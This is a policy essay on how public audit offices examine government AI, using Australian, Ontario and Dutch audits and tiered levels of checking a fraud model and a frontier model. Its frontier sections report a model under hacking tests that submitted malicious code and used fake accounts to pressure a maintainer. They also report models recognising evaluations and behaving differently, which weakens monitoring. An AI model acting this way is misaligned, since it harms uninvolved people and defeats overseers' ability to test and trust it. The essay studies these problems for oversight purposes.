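The 14 models had 33 design documents in total. The auditors found no evidence of approval for 15 of them, yet staff had signed quality checklists recording all 33 as "reviewed and accepted" before the models went into use. The tax office replied that it may have recorded later approvals elsewhere, and acknowledged that its record-keeping needed to improve. A questionnaire would presumably have missed this problem, because the tax office would have answered that it reviewed its design documents.

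The auditors also walked through the tax office's systems, analysed selected models and looked at how staff controlled changes to the code. In some cases staff had altered code and then reviewed their own changes. The platform on which data scientists built and ran the models had security approval on condition that the tax office confirmed certain controls worked. By June 2024 the office had not completed all of these checks or planned the remaining ones, and nobody had read the cloud supplier's security reports for two years.

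One group of models estimates which taxpayers have wrongly claimed work expenses. In the tax office's own tests on data from 2015 to 2020, the share of selected cases with wrong claims was 19 percentage points higher than with the previous method. Later monitoring reports left out the old method's results, so readers could not tell whether this large gain had lasted.

The tax office did not complete a properly approved privacy check until about 11 months after the first of these models went into use. It then concluded that no fuller assessment was necessary because the project was business as usual. Its ethics team had asked the data scientists for updates in December 2023 and again in February 2024 but received no reply. The auditors could report this because they had access to internal emails.

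Auditor-General McLiesh writes in the foreword that the audit office will focus on governance while it builds the skills to test more deeply how AI tools work in practice. The audit therefore covers in detail how the tax office managed its models, but includes very little about how often they were wrong.

The tax office audit was also expensive, costing about A$893,000 and taking a team of ten. By June 2024, 56 government bodies had told the audit office that they had adopted AI. Auditing them all at that price would cost about A$50 million. The actual total would be lower because most of them use far less AI than the tax office, but auditors will still have to choose which bodies to audit.

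The Australian Taxation Office agreed to all seven recommendations and repeated this publicly in *ATO welcomes ANAO audit report on Governance of AI* (2025). Better evidence that the audit had an effect is that the office finally completed an ethics assessment of the work-expenses models in December 2024, while the audit was still under way. Other changes were slower. The office moved the expected date for its AI policy from 2024 to December 2025, and gave itself until December 2026 to introduce regular monitoring of its models.

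### What the Australian parliament did next

In an earlier audit of the government's accounts, the auditors had noted that 36 public bodies were using AI or other emerging technology, most of them without a policy for it. This had led Parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit to open an inquiry in September 2024, which got answers from 40 bodies.

The parliamentary audit committee reported in March 2025 (Department of the House of Representatives, *Audit Committee recommends whole of government framework for AI use*, 2025). According to iTnews' *Gov needs to run an AI use census*, it called for legislation on how the public sector may use AI, compulsory rules, standard definitions and a census of individual public servants' use. The committee's chair, Linda Burney, wrote of a "very grave concern" that the technology would outpace the government's ability to govern it.

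In October 2025, the web page of the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit still listed no government response. Australia's stricter policy on government AI took effect two months later. The audit and the inquiry may have contributed to it, but the government was revising its AI rules anyway.

### Chatbots, face recognition and doctors' notes in Ontario

The Auditor General of Ontario heads a provincial rather than a national audit office, but the office's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) comes closer to assessing the quality of individual AI products than the British and Australian audits do. The auditors worked to Canadian standards and gave reasonable assurance. Senior managers at the responsible ministry had accepted the nine audit criteria as suitable.

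The auditors first looked at how civil servants used AI. Network records showed that 12,000 of them had visited about 400 AI websites between April and August 2025, and a security tool rated 244 of those sites as unsafe. Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only approved chatbot, accounted for 6 per cent of the use of generative AI sites. Only 3 per cent of staff had taken the government's course on responsible use of AI. The ministry could see which sites staff visited but could not monitor whether they uploaded personal information there, so neither it nor the auditors could say whether any data had leaked.

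The safety ratings came from Microsoft Defender, so they are weak evidence about the safety of Microsoft's competitors, and the auditors report no second rating to compare them with. The auditors recommended steering staff towards a Microsoft chatbot, but they had a good reason besides the ratings, since Ontario's agreement with Microsoft keeps the data in Canada and closed to other organisations. The ministry told the auditors that it had since blocked high-risk sites and that Copilot Chat had about 23,000 users a month. The auditors have not yet verified this and will check it in a follow-up after two years.

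The auditors then examined a system that will let residents prove their identity online by face recognition. They assessed it against Ontario's directive on AI, which requires suppliers to train and test systems on representative data. The supplier had tested the system on 214 people and acknowledged in its report that this was too few. A later test of whether the system could detect a faked face covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry had not challenged the report on either test.

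A small sample can easily hide unfair treatment. If a minority made up 5 per cent of the 214, the test would have included about 11 of its members. Even if the system wrongly rejected one in 20 people from that group, it would have had a better than even chance of accepting all 11. The ministry agreed with the recommendation to validate suppliers' tests, but said it had planned a phased launch with more diverse testers and that people could still use services in person.

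The most striking findings concern "AI scribes", products that listen to a doctor's appointment and write the medical note. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 suppliers from which doctors may buy them. During selection, it sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated appointments, and medical professionals checked the resulting notes. Twelve of the 20 approved products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

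All 20 won approval because accuracy counted for so little. The table shows the points available and the average score of the approved suppliers.

| What bidders could score points for | Maximum | Average of approved suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls, except bias | 120 | 83 |
| Security, including risk assessments and outside audits | 93 | 55 |
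| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Formats and languages for notes | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Controls on bias | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

The pass mark was 371. A bidder with no points at all for security, accuracy and bias could still have scored 407.

Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give these criteria more weight, arguing that the weight was appropriate once the compulsory first-stage requirements were included. That argument is not very convincing, because suppliers passed the first stage by declaring that they met the requirements. But Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future, which should fix the main fault whatever the weights. It also agreed to ask for bias test results and to consider live demonstrations.

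Two recordings are too few to estimate how often a product makes mistakes, and one drug with an awkward name could account for many of the twelve wrong entries. But the products may do worse in a surgery, because suppliers produced their notes out of the evaluators' sight and could have run each recording several times and sent the best result. Doctors are supposed to check the notes, though the products do not require them to confirm that they have. The auditors cite no case in which an approved product harmed a patient.

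The auditors had a weaker basis for their criticism when they compared Ontario's AI strategy with those of other governments and companies. They criticised it for lacking deadlines, a budget, a list of banned uses and any consideration of the environment. Setting deadlines is ordinary good management. But whether to ban certain uses of AI is a political choice, and Ontario's law allows but does not require the government to make such rules. The ministry still agreed to the recommendation, perhaps because it only had to research other strategies and adopt similar elements where they suited Ontario.

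### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit began examining particular algorithms several years before most other audit offices. Its *Understanding algorithms* (2021) looked at some that the government was already using and found that they could be analysed and were not "black boxes". It recommended that the government publish clear definitions and quality requirements for algorithms.

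The Dutch government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit wrote one in consultation with many government organisations. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it used a risk analysis to choose nine algorithms from nine organisations and assessed each against the requirements. Some were simple aids, such as one that helps send traffic fines to the right address. Others partly automated a decision, for instance on housing benefit.

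Six of the nine Dutch government algorithms audited failed to meet the basic requirements. The auditors chose these nine for their risk, so the failure rate can't be applied to Dutch government algorithms in general. The auditors also set their own criteria, which made the criteria more open to dispute, but waiting for the government to write its own requirements may delay an audit for a long time.

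The auditors considered the risks of abandoning an algorithm as well as the risks of using one. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that the Social Insurance Bank had stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets, after which its staff had more manual work and got fewer warnings of possible misuse. An audit that considered only the risks of using AI would have recorded this as an improvement.

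Checks on governance can miss errors in the software itself, as a later Dutch case shows. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that government inspectors, not the audit office, investigated software that the probation service uses in some 44,000 cases a year to help judge whether people will reoffend. Judges rely on the resulting reports when they decide on sentences and early release. The inspectors found that the software was wrong 20 per cent of the time, which would be about 8,800 cases a year.

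In one of its algorithms, Oxrec, the formulas for convicted people and suspects had been swapped since 2018. Oxrec also relied on old data about Swedish prisoners and left out serious psychological problems. In most cases, these faults led it to underestimate the risk of reoffending.

An auditor who confirmed that Oxrec had an owner, a risk assessment and a signed approval would not have noticed the swapped formulas. Finding them required comparing the formulas in the software with the ones its designers intended, or running a few cases with known answers. Neither check takes deep knowledge of AI for a formula of this kind, but the auditor has to think of examining the software itself, and organisations have to keep the original specification.

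### Large language models and frontier safety

None of these audits included the auditors' own tests of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The Ontario audit came closest, since AI scribes typically use such a model to write the note, but Supply Ontario arranged the test and medical professionals marked it. The auditors compared the markers' comments with the scores. Staff at the Australian tax office could use eight publicly available generative AI tools that the agency had rated low-risk. The auditors examined how the agency approved the tools but did not test them.

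Ontario's auditors reviewed tests in which doctors had already judged the medical notes, so they did not need that skill themselves. They found that the approval process had largely ignored the doctors' results. But they could report only on errors that somebody else had looked for. Nobody had properly tested the scribes on patients with different accents, for example, so the auditors could establish that a proper test was missing but not whether the products failed those patients.

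The audits also had little to do with promises about the most capable models. Their criteria came from rules and plans for the government's own use of AI, and from standards and good practice. None of the auditors checked what a government had done about the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul statement on thresholds for severe risk, or examined how well an AI institute tests models. The British auditors explicitly excluded the regulation of AI in the wider economy from their 2024 report.

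That exclusion was reasonable at the time, because Britain's AI institute opened during the fieldwork and had hardly any performance to audit. That reason is weaker now that the institute has done three years of work. Government use of AI is also easier to audit, since it involves contracts, spending and members of the public who can complain. A pledge on frontier risks may produce little more than meetings and research papers until something goes wrong.

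Auditors could fairly easily apply the method of the Australian tax audit to an AI institute. They could choose 14 models that the institute had tested and count how many had evidence on file for each step of the testing, using a table like the one for the tax office. They would not need to run any of the models, and parliament would learn a good deal if none of them had evidence for a particular step.

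## Where technical expertise runs out

Auditors could count the test records in an AI institute's files, as Australian auditors did at the tax office, without knowing whether the tests were any good. Judging a test takes different skills from finding its records, and running one takes still more. To see where an ordinary audit team would have to stop, suppose a department has promised to test every high-impact AI system before using it, as American agencies must.

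### Checking a fraud model

The department pays benefits and has bought a model that picks out claims for fraud investigation. The model will sometimes flag honest claimants, who then wait weeks for their money. Under the department's rules, the share of honest claims flagged may differ by no more than two percentage points between people born in the country and people born abroad. The department's test report gives 4 per cent for the first group and 5 per cent for the second, so the model appears to meet the limit.

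Auditors could check the promise at five levels. The times in the table are rough estimates for one system, and an office doing its first audit of this kind would need longer.

| Level of checking | Skills | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The test report exists | Ordinary audit skills | The department's files | A day or two |
| 2. Records show that the test took place | IT audit, such as reading logs and matching version numbers | Test data, results and logs, some of which the supplier may hold | One to three weeks |
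| 3. The test was suitable | Statistics, machine learning and knowledge of the benefits system | As above, plus the people who designed the test and details of the training data | One to two months |
| 4. The auditors repeat the test | Programming and data science | The model itself and claimants' personal data, on secure computers | Two to four months |
| 5. The auditors design new tests | As above, plus enough experience to guess where such models fail | As above, plus permission to feed the model altered claims | Six months or more |

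At level 1, the auditors ask for the report, see that an official signed it three weeks before the launch, and pass the department. That pass would be wrong if the official had copied the two figures from the supplier's brochure and nobody had run a test.

At level 2, the auditors ask for the records behind the report. They find a file of 10,000 past claims that investigators had cleared as honest, the model's verdict on each, and a log whose version number matches the model now in use. People born in the country made 9,800 of the claims, and the model flagged 392 of these (4 per cent). People born abroad made 200, and the model flagged ten (5 per cent). The test clearly took place, but 200 claims are too few to show whether the model meets the limit. Ten wrong flags out of 200 are compatible with a true rate between about 2 and 9 per cent.

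A reviewer with some knowledge of statistics would notice this at level 3 and would also ask where the claims came from. Beckstrom, chief data scientist at the innovation lab of Norway's audit office, warns in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* that if developers test a model on the data they built it with, the results will most likely look better than they should. Another weakness is that the claims in the department's file may not resemble ordinary honest claims, because investigators had a reason to look at them.

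Suppose the department accepts the criticism and tests the model on 5,000 new honest claims from each group, better chosen this time. It reports 200 wrong flags for people born in the country and 250 for people born abroad, the same rates of 4 and 5 per cent as before. The reviewer finds nothing wrong with the test plan. The pass would still be false if the script that recorded the results had a fault that hid more wrong flags for people born abroad. This could happen if the script entered every claim with a blank field as "not flagged" and people born abroad left more fields blank.

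If auditors repeated the test at level 4 with their own script, they would count 205 wrong flags (4.1 per cent) in one group and 400 (8 per cent) in the other. The gap is nearly four points, about twice the limit. If people born abroad make 100,000 honest claims a year, the model would wrongly flag 3,000 more of those claims than the department reported. The swapped formulas in the Dutch probation software were a mistake of this kind.

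The supplier then corrects the model, and the department and the auditors both get 4 and 5 per cent. These figures are correct, but they are averages. At level 5, the auditors take 1,000 honest claims by people born abroad and delete the previous address from each, as if the claimant had only just arrived. The model flagged 50 of these claims before the change and flags 190 afterwards. Newcomers made only 2 per cent of the claims from people born abroad in the department's test, so they barely affected the average. Auditors who only repeated that test would have passed a model that wrongly flags almost one in five honest newcomers.

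New tests can also produce a false pass, because auditors can't anticipate every flaw. If the auditors had deleted telephone numbers instead of addresses, they might have found nothing.

A reader who learns only that auditors "checked the testing" cannot tell which of these things they did. The word "audit" is also unclear, because laws and policies may use it for an organisation's assessment of itself or for a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data, as the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out. Most published audits of government AI stop at level 2 or reach level 3 in places. Ontario's auditors got further with AI scribes because doctors had already marked the notes.

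### Checking a frontier model

Suppose an AI institute promises to test whether each new frontier model keeps to the limits its users set. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) already tests models on related subjects, and its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. Suppose the promised test gives a model 1,000 simulated office tasks, each with a rule such as "do not email anyone outside the company", and the model breaks the rule in five of them, or 0.5 per cent.

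| Level of checking | What auditors would need | How a pass could be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The test report exists | Ordinary audit skills and the institute's files | The developer changed the model between the test and the release |
| 2. Records show that the test took place | Security clearance, and people or software to read 1,000 transcripts | The tasks were so easy that hardly any model would have broken a rule |
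| 3. The test was suitable | Researchers who have run such tests themselves | The plan looks sound, but the model could tell that the tasks were simulated |
| 4. The auditors repeat the test | The developer's permission, secure computers and a large computing budget | The model recognises the test again and behaves just as well |
| 5. The auditors design new tests | A research team much like the institute's own | The model breaks rules in a kind of task that nobody thought to try |

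Levels 1 and 2 are barely harder than for the fraud model. A good audit team could match the version numbers and confirm that 1,000 transcripts exist. Level 3 is harder for the frontier model. Each benefit claim in the fraud test was either honest or not, so a statistician can say how well the test measured the model's errors. But nobody has a complete list of the situations in which a frontier model might misbehave, so nobody can say how well 1,000 tasks represent them.

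Auditors would also struggle to find a standard for what counts as a suitable test. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a 2026 review of work on auditing whole AI systems, found more than 28 approaches to auditing 33 qualities. More than 66 per cent of the audits were only concepts or proposals. Over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor should be, which the review attributes to the lack of enforceable standards.

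For level 4, an audit office could get some of the software for free, since AISI has released its Inspect testing toolkit and, in June 2026, added other parts of the code behind its tests. The office would still need the model, which belongs to the developer, and a secure place to run it. Even specialists can fail to run tests securely. In July 2026, models that AISI was testing for hacking skills took unsanctioned actions against real people uninvolved in the test. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, according to AISI (2026). The attempt did no real-world harm, and AISI has since strengthened its security. An audit office with two data scientists should probably not try to run such tests alone.

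The results also go out of date quickly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. A four-month audit of one test might therefore describe a model that the developer has already replaced.

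Brundage and colleagues also rate audits of AI developers on a four-grade scale, according to how much confidence the audits can give. An audit at the top grade could rule out any serious deception by the company. The two highest grades are not yet feasible, and an audit office that hired excellent specialists would be joining a field in which no one currently achieves more than the lowest.

### What auditors can do today

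Much of the evidence about audit offices' AI skills concerns auditors who use AI, and it shows little about whether they could audit it. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing* (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025) treats these as two separate questions. Brazil's auditors, for example, have used a program called Alice since 2017 to look for irregularities in public tenders, and the Philippine office uses AI to find unusual transactions among millions. An auditor could work with such tools every day and still be unable to judge whether a fraud model treats newcomers fairly. The skills do overlap, since people who build an office's own tools can usually write code and handle large data files, which they would need to do to repeat a test.

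The OECD's *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit* (Heyaca and Pallotta, 2026) reports on public audit institutions' own use of AI, drawing on consultations with 15 of them in 14 countries and the EU. Thirteen trained their staff in AI, and 13 had at least one AI tool in regular operation (counts calculated from percentages in Digital Watch's *OECD finds audit institutions are building AI capacity but struggling to scale*). Ten had an AI strategy. Yet limited in-house technical expertise was among the main obstacles to using AI more widely. If these institutions lack the expertise to extend their own tools, few are likely to have much available for testing other organisations' tools.

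Auditors are also focused mostly on using AI. INTOSAI chose "The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing" as a theme of its 2025 congress, as Du reports in an article of the same name. *From sceptics to enthusiasts*, a survey of 557 public auditors in Europe by Alonso-Morales, Saez-Martín and colleagues, found that respondents saw strong benefits in AI but were only moderately willing to use it.

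The August 2026 strategy of Britain's National Audit Office has one scale for the office's own use of AI and another for auditing the government's use of it. On the second scale, the office places itself on the lowest step from 2025, developing basic methods and skills. It expects to complete a small number of case studies in 2026–27 and to apply consistent methods in priority audits between 2027 and 2029. It expects auditing AI to become a routine part of its work only in 2030–35. A working group will consider during 2026–27 how the office should build up its capabilities and methods.

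The office is candid about its timetable, and smaller offices may well take longer. Even at the upper steps, the office describes its task as assessing services, decisions, governance, risks and controls, and does not commit to testing models. The basic AI training it plans for all staff covers responsible use, risks and professional judgement. This should help them use AI better but probably won't equip them to test it.

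Genaro-Moya and colleagues describe algorithm auditing as an area that audit offices have not yet explored. That is a little too strong, given the Dutch audit of nine algorithms in 2022, but their reasons are plausible. Few auditors have the necessary training, there is little experience to learn from, and manuals are scarce. They also cite a European Court of Auditors survey in which most of the EU's audit offices named insufficient technical skills among the challenges of AI. Their study relies on documents, so it can show that offices report a skills shortage but not how large it is.

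*Relevant SAIs*, a report on IDI's work in 2025, gives a rough idea of the numbers in developing countries. It records that 56 auditors had completed IDI's technology training programme. Twenty offices had drawn up a strategic plan for technology audits, and 21 had issued a report aimed at improving their government's use of technology, four fewer than IDI's target. These audits dealt with technology in general, so presumably fewer people are trained to examine an AI model. IDI also planned to design a course for specialist technology auditors in 2025 but did not, because it had decided to redesign its whole technology programme around AI and standard audit methods.

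*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that most oversight bodies, in rich countries as well as poor ones, still lack the technical capacity for algorithmic audits, and that in the Global South state capacity limits everything else.

### Hiring specialists or borrowing them

Audit offices could hire technical experts, but governments struggle to recruit them. The OECD's *Building an AI-Ready Public Workforce* (2026) notes that some governments run special programmes to attract scarce technology staff. Genaro-Moya and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 1 per cent of AI graduates in the United States chose government jobs. The US tax agency has had to rely on people on temporary assignment for its data science.

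A large office could probably afford a team of specialists. If each cost £250,000 a year, including pension and overheads, a team of five would cost £1.25 million, a little over 1 per cent of the National Audit Office's yearly net cost. The pay scale is more likely to be the problem, since the specialists might earn more than their managers, and a frontier developer could easily offer them several times as much. Many of the offices that audited the Sustainable Development Goals could spare only two auditors for that work, and they could not staff a team of five.

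An audit office would need more than one good hire. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists the knowledge that AI auditors need, from statistics and software engineering to business processes and law. A machine-learning expert might repeat the fraud test correctly without realising that newcomers have no previous address to declare, which a benefits officer could have explained.

A government could instead pool its specialists in a central body. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests one to review the US government's high-impact AI systems, much as a White House office reviews major regulations. Auditors could draw on its expert reviews, but if the body belonged to the government they would have to audit it too, which would take some expertise of their own. The paper also argues that "deference to audit requires auditors" and that the US audit office would need investment in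 technical capacity.

An audit office can also bring in outside experts, as INTOSAI's standards allow. This should be enough for the fraud model, because any large university has statisticians who could review the test, and few of them will have worked for the supplier. But the office must check the quality of the experts' work, and an office that cannot tell a good test from a bad one may also be unable to tell a good review from a bad one. It could ask two experts to review the test separately and then look into whatever they disagree about. This doubles the fee but does not require the auditors to know the answer in advance.

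This works less well for frontier models. Most people who have tested them work for developers, AI institutes or the few organisations that developers give access to, so it is hard to find two who are independent of both the institute and each other.

### Sharing methods and people

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom produced a joint guide, *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, to try to reduce the need for specialists. It was first published in 2020. The *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* from the German office, the Bundesrechnungshof, describes it as the first internationally agreed guidance of its kind. The guide draws partly on the offices' pilot audits and includes a catalogue of audit questions.

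Any competent auditor could ask many of the questions, such as Beckstrom's examples of whether the agency had a clear goal for the model and whether anyone can maintain it once the consultants have left. Auditors don't need expert knowledge of machine learning to use the guide, but they do need a good grasp of the principles, an understanding of the common programming languages, and enough computing power, often from a cloud service. The guide should therefore help an office most at level 3, where a catalogue of questions can remind a generalist to ask whether the developers used the same data for building and testing.

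The guide is dated, though. The National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, which introduced the guide, explains that the office's auditors were not yet finding many machine-learning models in government decision-making. The guide fits best where an agency has trained a model on its own data for a single task, as with the fraud model. If a department buys a chatbot that runs on a frontier model, it will usually have no record of the training data, so an auditor can learn little by asking the department about it.

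Offices could also share people. IDI is forming 15 teams, each with two auditors, two technology experts and a leader, for a project that runs until March 2027. IDI's *AI & Tech in Audit* lists ten subjects for the teams, such as fraud detection and financial audit. All ten concern the use of AI in auditing rather than the auditing of governments' AI, although IDI regards both as part of its job. But offices could copy the model, and if twelve each paid for one specialist, together they would have a respectable team.

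A shared team would be most useful at level 3, because a specialist in Norway can criticise the design of a Latvian test without seeing anyone's benefit claim. It would be harder for a shared team to repeat the test, since the law may give only the national office's staff access to personal data. The specialists would also need local knowledge. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* argues that the capacity to evaluate AI should grow in the regions where the systems run, among people who know the conditions there. A team based in northern Europe might not think to test the fraud model on claims from several families who share one telephone.

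### Letting AI do the testing

AI tools may ease this shortage of expertise faster than hiring will. In *Building a future Digital audit workforce* (2026), Schreyer and Willig, two auditors at Switzerland's audit office, describe AI agents that can access real data and systems and handle realistic tasks with no single correct answer. In *Preparing for a Digital Audit Workforce* (2026), Willig and Schreyer report that the four largest accounting firms expect agents to contribute 20 to 30 per cent of a typical financial audit by 2029.

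An AI agent would save auditors the most time at level 4, where much of the work is programming. With access to the fraud model and the claims, it could write a script, repeat the test and report the 8 per cent, perhaps overnight. It could also help at level 3, where most current models would immediately flag that 200 claims are too few.

An agent can't obtain a model that the supplier refuses to share. The office also stays responsible for the result. If an agent reports 14 faults in a test and the department disputes nine of them, the office must decide who is right and explain its decision to a parliamentary committee. Alonso-Morales and colleagues make a similar point about auditors' caution, which fits a profession that must be able to explain and trace its evidence.

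### Relying on AI institutes and private evaluators

An audit office that cannot test frontier models could use the findings of people who can. Its country's AI institute could help it audit ordinary government systems but can't vouch for its own tests, and foreign institutes may be too close to that institute to judge those tests independently. AISI, for example, has agreed with its Australian counterpart to collaborate on good practice in testing.

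Private evaluators are another possibility. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review "relatively lightweight" and disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

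METR deserves credit for stating all this at the top of the review. But an audit office relying on the review would have had a second opinion on Anthropic's account of the model, not a test of the model. The veto matters even though Anthropic did not use it, because readers cannot know whether a company with such a right has blocked other reviews. Terms like these may become less common, as Anthropic has since announced deeper access for independent evaluators and METR expects different terms for its future work.

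Brundage and colleagues propose a more orderly system in which accredited private auditors would examine frontier developers. A separate body, using government-approved standards, would check the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. This would help audit offices a great deal, because accreditation would serve the same purpose as a boiler engineer's licence. The system is still a proposal, and several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and might benefit from it. Brundage and colleagues also chose private auditors partly to avoid depending entirely on governments for technical expertise.

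### When the specialists are unsure

A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use. Specialists have not solved this problem, so audit offices would still face it with better access and more skilled staff.

In May 2026 AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reported on interviews with 25 experts from frontier developers, government, universities and non-governmental organisations. It concluded that current oversight methods largely work well on today's AI systems but that their foundations are likely to weaken. Frontier models are getting better at recognising tests and adjusting their behaviour. The experts disagreed about how much can be learned from "honeypots", which are staged situations meant to bring out bad behaviour in a model before release.

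By December AISI had more evidence from its tests of unreleased models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

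Anthropic's investigators examined signs of its models' internal states during automated tests of their behaviour. In 43 per cent of the test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, they found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a concrete choice. The share was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for the older Opus 5. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

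In the invented office test, suppose the model gave some sign of recognising the test in 800 of its 1,000 tasks and never broke the rule in those. In the other 200 it broke the rule five times, a rate of 2.5 per cent. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, the true rate might be closer to 2.5 per cent than to the 0.5 per cent in the report. It might also be close to neither figure, because the 200 tasks could have been harder than the rest and a model can recognise a test without giving any sign of it.

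OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. It also explains where each falls short. Monitoring in real use is less artificial than a test, but it happens too late to fulfil a promise to test before release.

### Whether auditors need to repeat the science

Many auditors would say they do not need to repeat the science, only to check that competent people did it independently and that officials acted on the result. Financial auditors do something similar when they rely on an actuary's valuation of a pension fund. Beckstrom writes that auditing an algorithm does "not necessarily" require highly specialised knowledge, since it has much in common with auditing any other project.

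The argument is good, and nearly sufficient for the fraud model. An auditor with no knowledge of machine learning can ask who ran the test, whether the supplier paid them, what they criticised and what the department did about it. If the department had hired university statisticians to test the model, they would have spotted the small sample and might well have found the faulty script. The auditor could then have reported with some confidence without doing the work at levels 3 to 5. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) also supports the idea that the people matter as much as the technology, concluding that evidence about an AI system's reliability is credible only if people with the right expertise, independence and authority interpret it and act on it. An organisation should therefore settle in advance who decides and how it will handle disagreements.

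But Beckstrom makes this conditional on the agency having thorough documentation and staff who understand the model. If a supplier tested its own product and the agency only filed the result, the auditor has no independent testing to rely on. The auditor can report that gap as a finding, but cannot determine whether the model works.

The comparison with actuaries also holds only if an outsider can recognise competence. Actuaries pass examinations, belong to a professional body and follow its standards. People who test frontier models have no equivalent, so an auditor has to go by their reputation and past work. Their independence is hard to establish too, because most need a developer's permission to work.

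For frontier models, an auditor cannot rely on experts' credentials and agreement where specialists doubt the test method itself. Suppose three well-qualified, independent teams each run the office test and find that the model breaks a rule in about 0.5 per cent of tasks. If the model recognised the test every time, their agreement would show only that it does so reliably, and the rate in real use might be five times higher. An auditor who checked the teams' credentials would still be correct to report that the institute had kept its promise to test the model. The auditor could also find out from the institute's letters and minutes whether the testers had warned ministers that the real rate might be higher.
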